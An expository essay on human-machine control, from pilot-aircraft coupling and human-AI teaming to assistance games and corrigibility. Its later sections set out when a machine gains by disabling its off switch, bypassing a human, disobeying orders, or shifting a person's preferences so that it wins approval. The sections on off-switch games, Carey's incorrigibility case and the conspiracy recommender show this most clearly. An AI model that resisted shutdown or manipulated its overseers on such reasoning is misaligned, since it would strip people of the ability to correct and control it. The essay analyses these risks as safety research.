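The crossover model also shows how a human and a machine can fail as a system when neither is faulty. Suppose the nose of an aircraft swings from side to side and the pilot tries to correct it. A prompt correction opposes the swing, but one that arrives half a cycle late pushes the nose in the direction it is already going. If the late correction is also at least as large as the error, the swings will not die out.

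Engineers measure lateness in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle, so half a cycle is 180 degrees. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the corresponding rule: for stability, the size of the correction has to fall below the size of the error before the lag reaches 180 degrees. The *phase margin* is the amount by which the lag at the crossover frequency falls short of 180 degrees. In the crossover model, 1/(jω) contributes 90 degrees of lag and the delay contributes ω_c × τ radians. Since a radian is about 57.3 degrees,

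phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ.

If the crossover frequency is 4 radians per second and the delay is 0.25 seconds, their product is 1 radian and the margin is about 33 degrees. This delay is at the slow end of the range given in the MIT notes as typical for a human, 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. If a new flight computer takes another 0.15 seconds to process the stick's signals, the product rises to 1.6 radians and the margin falls to about −2 degrees. A full swing at this frequency lasts about 1.6 seconds, so the total delay of 0.4 seconds is a lag of a quarter of a cycle. The 1/(jω) term adds another quarter cycle of lag, and the pilot's corrections now reinforce the swing.

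| Crossover frequency | Total delay | Phase margin | Behaviour of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rad/s | 0.25 s | about 33° | Swings die out |
| 4 rad/s | 0.40 s | about −2° | Swings slowly grow |
| 2.5 rad/s | 0.40 s | about 33° | Swings die out, but corrections are weaker |

The pilot reacts as quickly as before, and the aircraft does not swing when nobody touches the stick, but the two are unstable together. Engineers used to call such events pilot-induced oscillations. Some now prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the older name suggests that the pilot is at fault.

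The last row of the table shows what happens if the pilot slows down by correcting more gently. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, any crossover frequency below about 3.9 radians per second keeps the pair stable, and 2.5 restores the original margin. However, gentler corrections reduce accuracy. A disturbance that swings the nose about once every six seconds would have shrunk to roughly a quarter of its size before the new computer was installed, but now shrinks only to a little under half. Taking longer to react makes the problem worse because it adds to the delay. Responding to the swings with larger corrections also makes it worse because it raises the crossover frequency.

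Separate tests of pilot and machine are still useful, because an engineer who knew the delays and the pilot's usual strength of correction could have calculated that this failure would occur. But she could not learn from them whether he would adapt to the new computer by flying more gently, or how long that would take. A skilled operator can also hold an unstable machine steady, so that the two form a stable system. The simple simulated machines that McRuer and Krendel studied with a highly trained instructor pilot include one that diverges if left alone.

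MathWorks warns that the formula holds only around the crossover frequency and fails for sudden, discrete changes. McRuer and Krendel also found human behaviour easiest to describe when the operator had practised extensively on a machine with constant characteristics. In their standard case only the human adapts, which is why the human and machine cannot be tested separately. The analysis becomes much harder if the machine adapts too. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) treats that case, which is difficult because a pilot with delayed reactions has to predict the future state of a changing system.

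McRuer and Krendel accept treating the pilot and aircraft as one system as a method of analysis, but they don't conclude that the aircraft controls the pilot. They call the pilot an active and knowledgeable component of the system, and add that "in every sense he is in control".

### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods extended the idea of a single system from flying by hand, a continuous physical task, to control-room work, in which an operator mostly reads, plans and decides. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983), they proposed that designers treat the operator and the machine as one cognitive system, meaning one that uses knowledge to pursue goals and adapts its plans to circumstances. Their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) defines such a system more by what it does, especially how it keeps control of a changing situation, than by how its parts are built.

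A designer using the levels of automation decides which tasks the computer should take from the person. Hollnagel and Woods would have her ask instead what the person and the computer need in order to stay in control together. A bank that followed them would focus more on whether the officer and the model can together detect that a local factory's closure has put hundreds of borrowers out of work, and less on which of the two is better at assessing income.

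The boundary of a joint system depends on the purpose of the analysis. To study why the officer approved a particular loan, the bank might include only the officer, the model and the file. To study why approvals rose over a year, it would have to add the people who retrain the model and the manager who sets lending targets. This flexibility is useful, but it weakens the claim that human and machine *really* form one system, because analysts may also draw the boundary around the officer alone when that answers their question better.

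In 2004, Gary Klein, Woods and others listed ten challenges for machines that are supposed to work as members of a team. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) reports that these include being predictable to each other, accepting direction from each other and sharing an awareness of the situation. Schrills and Franke consider the list close in spirit to their own approach, but describe it as a checklist that does not explain where in the interaction each property has its effect.

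### From supervision to teaming

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) applies the idea of a team to *foundation models*, including large language models, which developers train on vast datasets and users can adapt to many tasks. Most of its examples come from defence and security, where supervisory control already had a troubled record. The US Army investigated its Patriot missile system, which had fired on friendly forces, and found that operators often lost track of what was in the air.

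Tsamados and colleagues describe five challenges that foundation models add. The models process data too fast, and on too large a scale, for a human supervisor to follow in time to intervene. They are poor at detecting and reporting their own limits, so the supervisor gets no reliable signal that she should step in. Their outputs vary, which makes it hard to tell normal behaviour from abnormal. Designers struggle to build a display that shows enough about such a system without overwhelming the operator. Finally, operators may lose the sense that they are the ones acting, and with it some of their feeling of moral responsibility.

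The paper's discussion of varying outputs argues that foundation models have no obvious place on the usual scale of automation, which runs from human work to machine work. On that scale, a more capable machine needs less from its operator. A foundation model is highly capable and can do many kinds of work, but it also depends on people to write its instructions, check its answers and try again. Its developers need human judgements to train it as well.

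Supervision, in their account, offers only *negative control*, in which the human corrects the system when something goes wrong. They contrast it with *positive control*, in which the human regularly contributes to what the system does, using its abilities as well as limiting its errors. A loan officer exercises negative control when she rejects a model's bad recommendation. She would exercise positive control if she told the model that an applicant's income was seasonal, asked it to reassess the file using a yearly average, and questioned the result. Control then comes from the human and machine as a team, not from the supervisor alone.

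They reserve the word "teaming" for arrangements in which human and machine can change roles as the work develops. They name four requirements, which they adapt from research on cooperative AI:

- **Shared representations.** Each member has a workable picture of the task, the roles, and what the other can and cannot do.
- **Communication.** Each can report a malfunction, a change of state or a degree of confidence while the work is under way.
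- **Commitment.** A member can bind itself to a course of action for a time, which makes it more predictable and makes a deviation easier to spot.
- **Conventions.** Repeated work together produces shared expectations, which shorten communication and may help prevent both excessive trust and distrust.

The paper identifies several obstacles. A review of 76 empirical studies of human-machine teams found a severe lack of testing in real settings. Most of the research used laboratory simulations and games, such as search-and-rescue exercises with virtual victims, and most teams worked together only briefly. Realistic trials with unpredictable models are expensive and need computing power that many researchers lack. Nobody has clear variables for judging whether a team behaves lawfully and acceptably, as opposed to effectively. Before any of this, an organisation has to decide how much risk it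 can accept. For some tasks, it may accept so little that no form of human control would make the model worth using.

Some of the five challenges are also objections to teaming. A partner that works too fast to follow and cannot report its own limits is no easier to cooperate with than to supervise. Tsamados and colleagues partly concede this. They call shared representation arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because people cannot interpret or predict these models well. They also expect established teams to avoid excessive trust. This is plausible, but a long and successful partnership could equally make an operator complacent, and short laboratory studies are badly suited to testing which happens.

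The argument for teaming is therefore stronger as a criticism of supervision than as proof that teaming is better. It also depends on features of current models, since Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervisory control may become the main approach again if the field moves to models that are easier to explain and predict. Glanville, by contrast, meant his argument to apply even to a heater.

### The dispute over the loop

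If human and machine form one system, the phrase "human in the loop" may put the wrong party at the centre. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that the phrase misdescribes many of the systems to which people apply it. The paper keeps the phrase for systems such as a video recommender, which makes the decisions itself and uses human corrections as additional input. In its other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and a program warns her that the patient has diabetes. She may change the prescription or explain that the patient's acute pain matters more. The paper calls this "AI in the loop" because the treatment would go ahead without the program.

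The label affects what a developer should test. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of the video program. For the physician's program, they want evidence about the whole process, including whether patients do better with the program. A program in charge can inherit bias from errors in its data and from its human teachers. When a program only advises, bias can also come from how a person interprets the advice.

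Natarajan and colleagues treat the two arrangements as nested. A program can lead the well-defined task of checking for dangerous drug combinations, which is part of the broader task of diagnosis that a physician should lead. The hypothetical bank combines the arrangements differently. When the officer makes a decision, she is in charge and the model advises her, so the AI is in her loop. Every three months, the bank uses her decisions to retrain the model, which makes her a human in the model's loop. Natarajan and colleagues also say that current foundation models fit more easily into arrangements where the AI leads and humans monitor it. Tsamados and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology.

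In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) want writers to stop describing deployed decision systems in terms of a loop. They distinguish a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, information comes from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery, closing the loop. In an information loop, a person receives news but isn't expected to act on it, as when friends keep someone "in the loop". A company that advertises a human in the loop can benefit from the suggestion of control while giving that person only information. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", which means making products look more environmentally friendly than they are.

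They argue that decision systems lack a loop's return path, because the results of decisions do not routinely go back to the many sources that supplied the information. They are also not satisfied by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal to put computers in the loop and humans at the centre, because it still implies a loop and reduces many kinds of cooperation to one dimension. They recognise a true loop in interactive machine learning, where people repeatedly correct a model that learns from them. But they say that such systems are far from being used for decisions with serious consequences, and that learning loops are not designed for oversight.

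The distinction between control and information is valuable, but the claim that there is no return path is overstated. Tsamados and colleagues point out that providers regularly update deployed models with new human input, through users' own adjustments and further training on human judgements. This return path exists, though it is slow and runs through a company. Wilson and colleagues are more convincing when they deny that it amounts to oversight. The loan officer's decision may influence next quarter's model without her having any way to find out how.

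Their paper also supports studying the pair by citing a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. When the AI was better than the humans, the combination did worse than the AI alone; otherwise, combining them tended to help. A bank that replaced its model with a more accurate one could therefore get less benefit from its officers, or end up with worse decisions than the new model would make alone. It would have to test officers and model together to find out.

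Schrills and Franke keep the concept of a loop and try to make it more precise. Their June 2026 model describes any agent, human or machine, by three functions: taking in information about a situation, comparing the situation with a reference such as a goal, and acting to reduce the difference. When human and machine share a task, each contributes to all three. This loop runs through the task itself, so it does not require the return path to every source of information that Wilson and colleagues found missing.

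They name a quality of good coupling for each function. *Input adequacy* means that human and machine together have enough correct information. In emergency care, a program may predict what treatment a patient will need, while the staff know that she does not speak the local language and will need more help. *Reference consonance* means that their aims and methods may differ but do not contradict each other. *Output operativity* means that each enables the other to take a useful next step. A message that electricity is expensive now helps a household less than a suggestion to run the dishwasher at ten in the evening.

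People often repair a weak coupling themselves. Programmers who use AI assistants, for example, add tests and rewrite the assistant's suggestions to supply facts about the project that it lacks. Schrills and Franke interpret this as a smaller loop inside the main one. Schrills and Franke also keep a distinction that Glanville's account plays down, which is that people set their own priorities while a machine gets its purpose from training or design.

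Schrills and Franke present the model as a framework for design and do not claim to have validated it. They leave open whether the three qualities are independent of each other and whether they predict behaviour better than existing measures do. Reference consonance can also be high when human and machine are both wrong. If an officer and a model both came to underestimate the same kind of risk, they would not contradict each other, so their coupling would score very well on that measure while the bank lost money. Schrills and Franke acknowledge that designers who have tools for closer integration must still decide how far integration should go.

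## The view that the machine should treat human input as evidence

People can rarely state their aims in full, which makes it hard to design a machine that shares them. The loan officer might ask for a model that recommends applicants who will repay, but she would still object if it favoured people who could repay only by selling their homes. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, propose building a machine that aims to serve whatever the human wants but starts out uncertain about what that is. The machine would treat her commands, corrections and use of the off switch as evidence of what she wants.

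In the Berkeley proposal, a command changes the probabilities that the machine assigns to different accounts of what the human wants, and the machine takes the action that scores best under the new probabilities. This will usually be the action she ordered, but it doesn't have to be, whereas a command from an outside controller settles what the machine should do. The human is still the only source of the aim, which defenders of the outside controller would welcome. But the best behaviour for each party now depends on how the other behaves, as it does for a pilot and an aircraft.

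### The assistance game

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's aims from their behaviour by looking for a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes, under which their actions would have been the best choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with using this method alone. A robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning might adopt the owner's aim and try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the owner acts as if no robot were there, and someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches an observer very little. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try making some.

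Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which later writers usually call, in a slightly more general form, an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, and one shared reward that depends on something only the human knows. The full definition consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
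- a reward function that scores each state and pair of actions, and depends on a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. In each round, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both play for the same total reward, although the robot cannot observe it directly. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have reason to do so because the robot can earn more reward for both if it has a better idea of θ.

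Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

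The paper also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones, on every measure the researchers used.

Teaching works well only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes behaviour literally does better with a human who is teaching than a robot that expects teaching does with a human who is not. This gives a designer who does not know how people will behave some reason to have the robot take their actions literally. In the office-supplies example, the teacher herself bears the small loss from the lesson. If a loan officer rejected a borderline applicant to show the model that it had become too lenient, the applicant would bear the loss.

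### The off switch as evidence

A machine with a fixed aim may have a reason to disable its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that is uncertain about its aim would leave the switch alone. In the game, the machine is considering one action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

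Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which value is correct, but the machine does not.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it would harm her, and the machine aims to benefit her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, the machine never gains by disabling the switch, and it does strictly better by deferring if the action might be either good or bad.

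Real people make mistakes. If she errs at rate *e* in both cases, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2, the value of acting at once, only when *e* is below 0.4. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that rates an action more likely good than bad should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad. A machine that was 95 per cent sure the action was good would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

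The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If she rejects good actions at rate *r* and approves bad ones at rate *b*, deferring is worth 6 − 6*r* − 4*b*. If the machine presents its proposals so persuasively that she approves all of them, then *r* = 0 and *b* = 1, and deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Her approval also stops being evidence. Approval from someone who errs one time in ten would raise the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to about 0.93, but approval from someone who approves everything leaves it at 0.6. The machine then has no reason to preserve her switch, and if asking her had even a slight drawback, bypassing her would be better. A reviewer who approves all the good proposals and 60 per cent of the bad ones is still useful, since deferring to her is worth 3.6.

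The paper reaches a more general result for a machine whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises with the action's value to her. P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term measures what her judgement contributes, and the second measures what would be lost if she overruled the machine at random. If the machine expects the action to be good and the human approves everything, both terms are zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

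Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A designer therefore cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. The off-switch game also treats the human's error rate as fixed, so nothing the machine does can make her judgement better or worse. This assumes some of the independence from the machine that the loan officer may be losing.

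### Learning enough to stop asking

If the machine learns, its uncertainty about what the human wants is only a temporary reason to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that either follows it or does what it currently estimates would best satisfy her preferences. If she never errs, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by disobeying some orders than by obeying them all. As its estimate of her preferences improves, it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best she could have given.

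With the numbers from the off-switch game, this can happen after a single approval. Suppose a reviewer who errs one time in ten has approved the action once, which raises the probability that it is good to about 0.93. If exactly the same action comes up again, acting at once is worth about 8.6 and deferring to her about 8.3. The machine stops asking because its remaining doubt, 7 per cent, is lower than her error rate of 10 per cent.

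Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from the human, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let her stop it. Supporters can reply that a machine that has really learned what she wants should stop asking, as a good assistant stops asking how his employer takes her coffee. This is a fair answer if the machine's conclusions are right, but people most need an off switch when the machine is wrong.

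Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the machine having no source of information about the human's aim other than her decision. Otherwise, the machine might do better by disabling its switch, learning about her aim elsewhere, and then deciding whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where a machine gets its information as well as on whether its uncertainty is accurate. The bank's model might eventually learn more about bad loans from repayment records than from the officer's decisions. It would then have less reason to defer to her, even though the records don't show whether she thinks a particular kind of lending is fair.

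### Wrong models of the human

Milli and colleagues test one way the machine's conclusions can be wrong. In their simulations, each action has several features, and the human's preferences are the weights she gives them. A robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about obeyed her less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model added irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with an exact model, but still learned to outperform the blindly obedient robot. They therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

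Missing features are dangerous because they make good orders look like mistakes. Suppose the loan officer rejects several applicants because she has heard that their employer is about to close a factory. If the model has no information about employers, its data will show only that she turned down people with good incomes. The more confidence the model assigns to its estimate of her preferences, the more readily it will treat these rejections as errors.

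Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would justify each one. If its model has the right features, some preferences nearly always will. If many orders can't be justified, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when none were. The test also relies on estimating the human's preferences as those that make her orders most probable. Robots that use this method are at least as likely to obey the first order as robots that infer her preferences in other ways.

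In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a programming error can defeat the whole approach. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, the programmers have put a plus sign where the minus should be. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty formula gives it a value of 54. The human's order to shut down is good evidence that θ is 1, and the machine may interpret it correctly. But the faulty formula rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is, so no evidence about θ can change the machine's choice. The faulty machine takes the risky action when θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the human could gain from all the other cases.

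The check that Milli and colleagues propose can miss such errors. Carey describes a machine that represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then always takes the worse action.

Programmers could instead make the machine obey every shutdown order, whatever it has concluded about the human's preferences. In Carey's example, this gives the human a strategy with an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty machine has a reason to take any route it can find that avoids the points where the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not help, because it may then shut itself down when nothing is wrong. A reward that exactly offsets what it would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch leaves the machine worse off. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately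 and that works even when the rest of the program is faulty. He thinks such a system is feasible within the framework, but does not construct one.

His proposal partly restores the outside controller, because the machine can treat most human input as evidence but one command has to work regardless of what the machine infers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another way to make machines *corrigible*, meaning that they let people modify them or switch them off. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach ranks a machine's objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets formal criteria for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

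### Private information

A machine may bypass a perfectly rational human even when its model of her is correct. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a machine that helps a woman delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code that works on one version only, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

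| Her operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because nothing happens | +5 |

If the machine always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected value of 1. If the machine instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, her choices when asked stay the same, but the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The machine accepts a loss of 1 on version 2.0 to gain the 3 that she would have refused on version 1.0.

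The machine can always defer without loss if the human has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, it was at first best for the machine to ask her about both kinds of code. Once she knew her computer's full version number, the pair could avoid the worst crash and complete more deletions if the machine ran one kind of code without asking, which raised the expected value from 1 to 4/3. Letting the machine send her a short message can also make it defer less often, although a machine that could tell her everything it had observed could always defer without loss.

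Bypassing the human benefits her in these examples, at least as measured by the game's payoff function. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may leave out things she cares about, and that designers need to know when a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is good. They assume a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They note that an earlier analysis by Freedman and Gleave found that the original off-switch results also depend on feedback being free.

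The loan officer and the model both have private information. She knows about the local factory, and the model has patterns from thousands of past loans. If a bank wanted the model to always defer to her, it might have to accept somewhat worse lending, or find a way for the model to show her much more of the basis for a recommendation. Control theorists face a related problem when two controllers with different information act on one system.

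### Aims that the machine changes

The assistance game treats θ as fixed, so the machine can learn what the human wants but cannot change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped to develop the original game, are among the authors. In their model, θ can change from one step to the next, and the machine's actions affect the change. Here θ covers anything about a person's state of mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

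The main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step totals 0 over two steps and +100 over three. Over three or more steps, the best strategy is therefore to change Bob's mind and keep it changed, although the original Bob would never have wanted the system to do this.

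The off-switch game has a similar weakness if a machine can change the human's preferences and then judge the result by her new ones. Deferring to a perfect human was worth 6 because she stopped the action in the four out of ten cases where it was bad for her. If the machine could first persuade her to like the action, it would be worth 10 in every case, and she would sincerely approve it. Unlike the approval of a human who approves everything through inattention, hers would be accurate evidence of what she now wants. If the loan officer gradually accepts more risk because of the model's recommendations, the bank can correctly infer from her decisions what she now considers acceptable. Whether deployed systems change people in this way is an empirical question.

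Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences the machine should serve, and find a serious flaw in each.

| Name | Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward the machine for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
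| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person into them, or make the person miserable in their service |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still produce unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment, provided the machine does not alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
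| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still draw the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person might come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

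The flaw in using initial preferences is less obvious than the others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues also show that mathematics alone cannot always identify bad influence. The same numbers that describe Bob and the conspiracy theories could describe someone whose new preferences most people would consider an improvement. Education and therapy are supposed to change people, so a rule against all influence would exclude some of the most useful things a machine could do. They conclude that designers will have to choose between excessive caution and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously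 optimistic because people manage to help one another without a theory that answers this question. Their examples are simple and show only that each answer *can* fail, not how often it would.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured against each other. If he was right, the machine may be estimating something that does not exist. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which reward function describes a person, but not about whether any does. The loan officer may value both prudence and mercy without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. More data about her decisions would make the machine more confident in its estimate without making the estimate true. A supporter could answer that a rough model of her preferences may still be good enough to help her. But the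 case for deferring to her depends on the machine's uncertainty being accurate, and its calculations would leave out the possibility that no reward function describes her.

### From small grids to Minecraft

For most of the history of assistance games, researchers could solve only very small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made the problem easier by proving that the best strategies can depend on just the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, rather than on everything that has happened so far. But the number of possible beliefs and strategies still grows very quickly. Their solution also assumes that both players can be programmed to follow an agreed plan, which they acknowledge in their 2016 paper is infeasible when one player is a person.

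*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier experiments as small two-dimensional grids with around ten or fewer possible values of θ and unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals, too many for a program to consider one by one. *The Oversight Game* calls *AssistanceZero* the first scalable approach to solving assistance games and reports that it gave effective help in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. It also says the approach may have advantages over the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because it explicitly represents the interaction and the machine's uncertainty about the goal. This is a large advance in scale, but a program can simulate the rules of a game world millions of times, while nobody can simulate a loan officer's career with the same confidence.

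*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that *AssistanceZero* and one earlier method work well in practice, but that designing algorithms that provably learn to play assistance games optimally remains an open problem. Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, so the paper concentrates on narrower classes of game, including one in which the players' task is to communicate.

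*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit that more computing power would not remove. Suppose that one action is best under one goal, while under another goal that action and one other are equally good. The machine initially considers the two goals equally likely. If it sees a perfectly rational human take the shared action, and she chooses at random between equally good actions, the probability of the first goal rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. If exactly the same actions are best under both goals, the machine learns nothing. For example, a loan officer who approves an applicant with a high income and no debts does what both a cautious bank and an ambitious one would want. The machine can learn which bank it works for only from the difficult applications, where her decisions are also most likely to be wrong. The paper proposes that the human choose her actions to be informative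 and that the machine interpret them accordingly, much as in the office-supplies example.

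## Whether randomness or feedback breaks the separation

Randomness mostly does not defeat human control. A chatbot may answer the same question in two different ways, and Tsamados and colleagues list this variation among the reasons why a person cannot supervise a foundation model as she would older machinery. Randomness does make a machine harder to test, but a person can be as separate from a random machine as from a predictable one. Only two kinds of feedback break that separation: outputs that affect how the person judges, and human replies that change how the machine responds.

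### The loan office in three lines

Let *x* be the loan file on the officer's desk, *h* the history that she shares with the model (earlier files, recommendations and decisions), and *m* the current model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model produces a recommendation *y* and the officer makes a decision *d*. At the end of the quarter, the bank uses its log *L* of files and decisions to produce the next model, *m*′:

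*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*, *m*)

*d* ~ *q*(*d* | *x*, *y*, *h*)

*m*′ = *T*(*m*, *L*)

Here *p* is the model's way of responding, *q* is the officer's, and *T* is the training procedure. Again, ~ means a random draw whose probabilities depend on what follows the bar.

If the officer judged independently of the model, *y* and the earlier recommendations in *h* would drop out of the line for her decision. If the model were fixed, the line for retraining would become *m*′ = *m*. Neither change would remove the sign ~, so the officer and the model could remain as random as before.

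| Dependence | Example | Part of the assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person's reply depends on the machine's outputs | The officer reads the recommendation before she decides | Independent judgement |
| The next parameters depend on logged replies | The bank retrains the model on her decisions | A fixed way of responding |
| The output depends on the shared history | A chatbot takes the whole conversation as its input | Separate testing, because the conversations depend on the user |
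| The output is a random draw | The model recommends approving a file with probability 0.8 | None |

The history has no effect on the bank's model, which uses only the file. A chatbot with fixed parameters still responds by a fixed rule, but the input to that rule includes the user's earlier replies, which depended on the chatbot's earlier answers. Its developer can test the rule on conversations she collected or invented, but real users may have conversations with it that she did not test.

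Retraining changes the machine's rule too. Blackwell points out in *Interacting with an Inferred World* that older AI programs kept data separate from the algorithms that processed them, while a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data. When the data consist of users' replies, the users help determine how the system behaves.

Separate tests can still be useful when the parts form a loop. Engineers can test a cruise-control computer and a car separately because connecting them doesn't change how either responds. Similarly, if an officer's habits were stable, the bank could show her made-up recommendations, measure how much each one changed her decision, and calculate her decisions with any future model. This stops working if experience changes how she uses recommendations, just as pilots change how they fly to suit the aircraft.

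The officer and the model can drift without any randomness. Suppose the officer alone would approve applicants with a default risk of up to 5 per cent, while the model recommends approving up to 9 per cent. Each quarter she moves a quarter of the way towards the model's limit, and retraining then moves the model halfway towards her new one. After one quarter she is at 6 per cent and the model is at 7.5. Both eventually settle at 6.6. Someone who knew both adjustments could have calculated this, but testing the officer and the model separately at the start would have revealed only their starting limits. If the model had started at 13 per cent, the same officer would have ended up at 8.2, so two branches with identical staff could lend differently for years because they bought different software.

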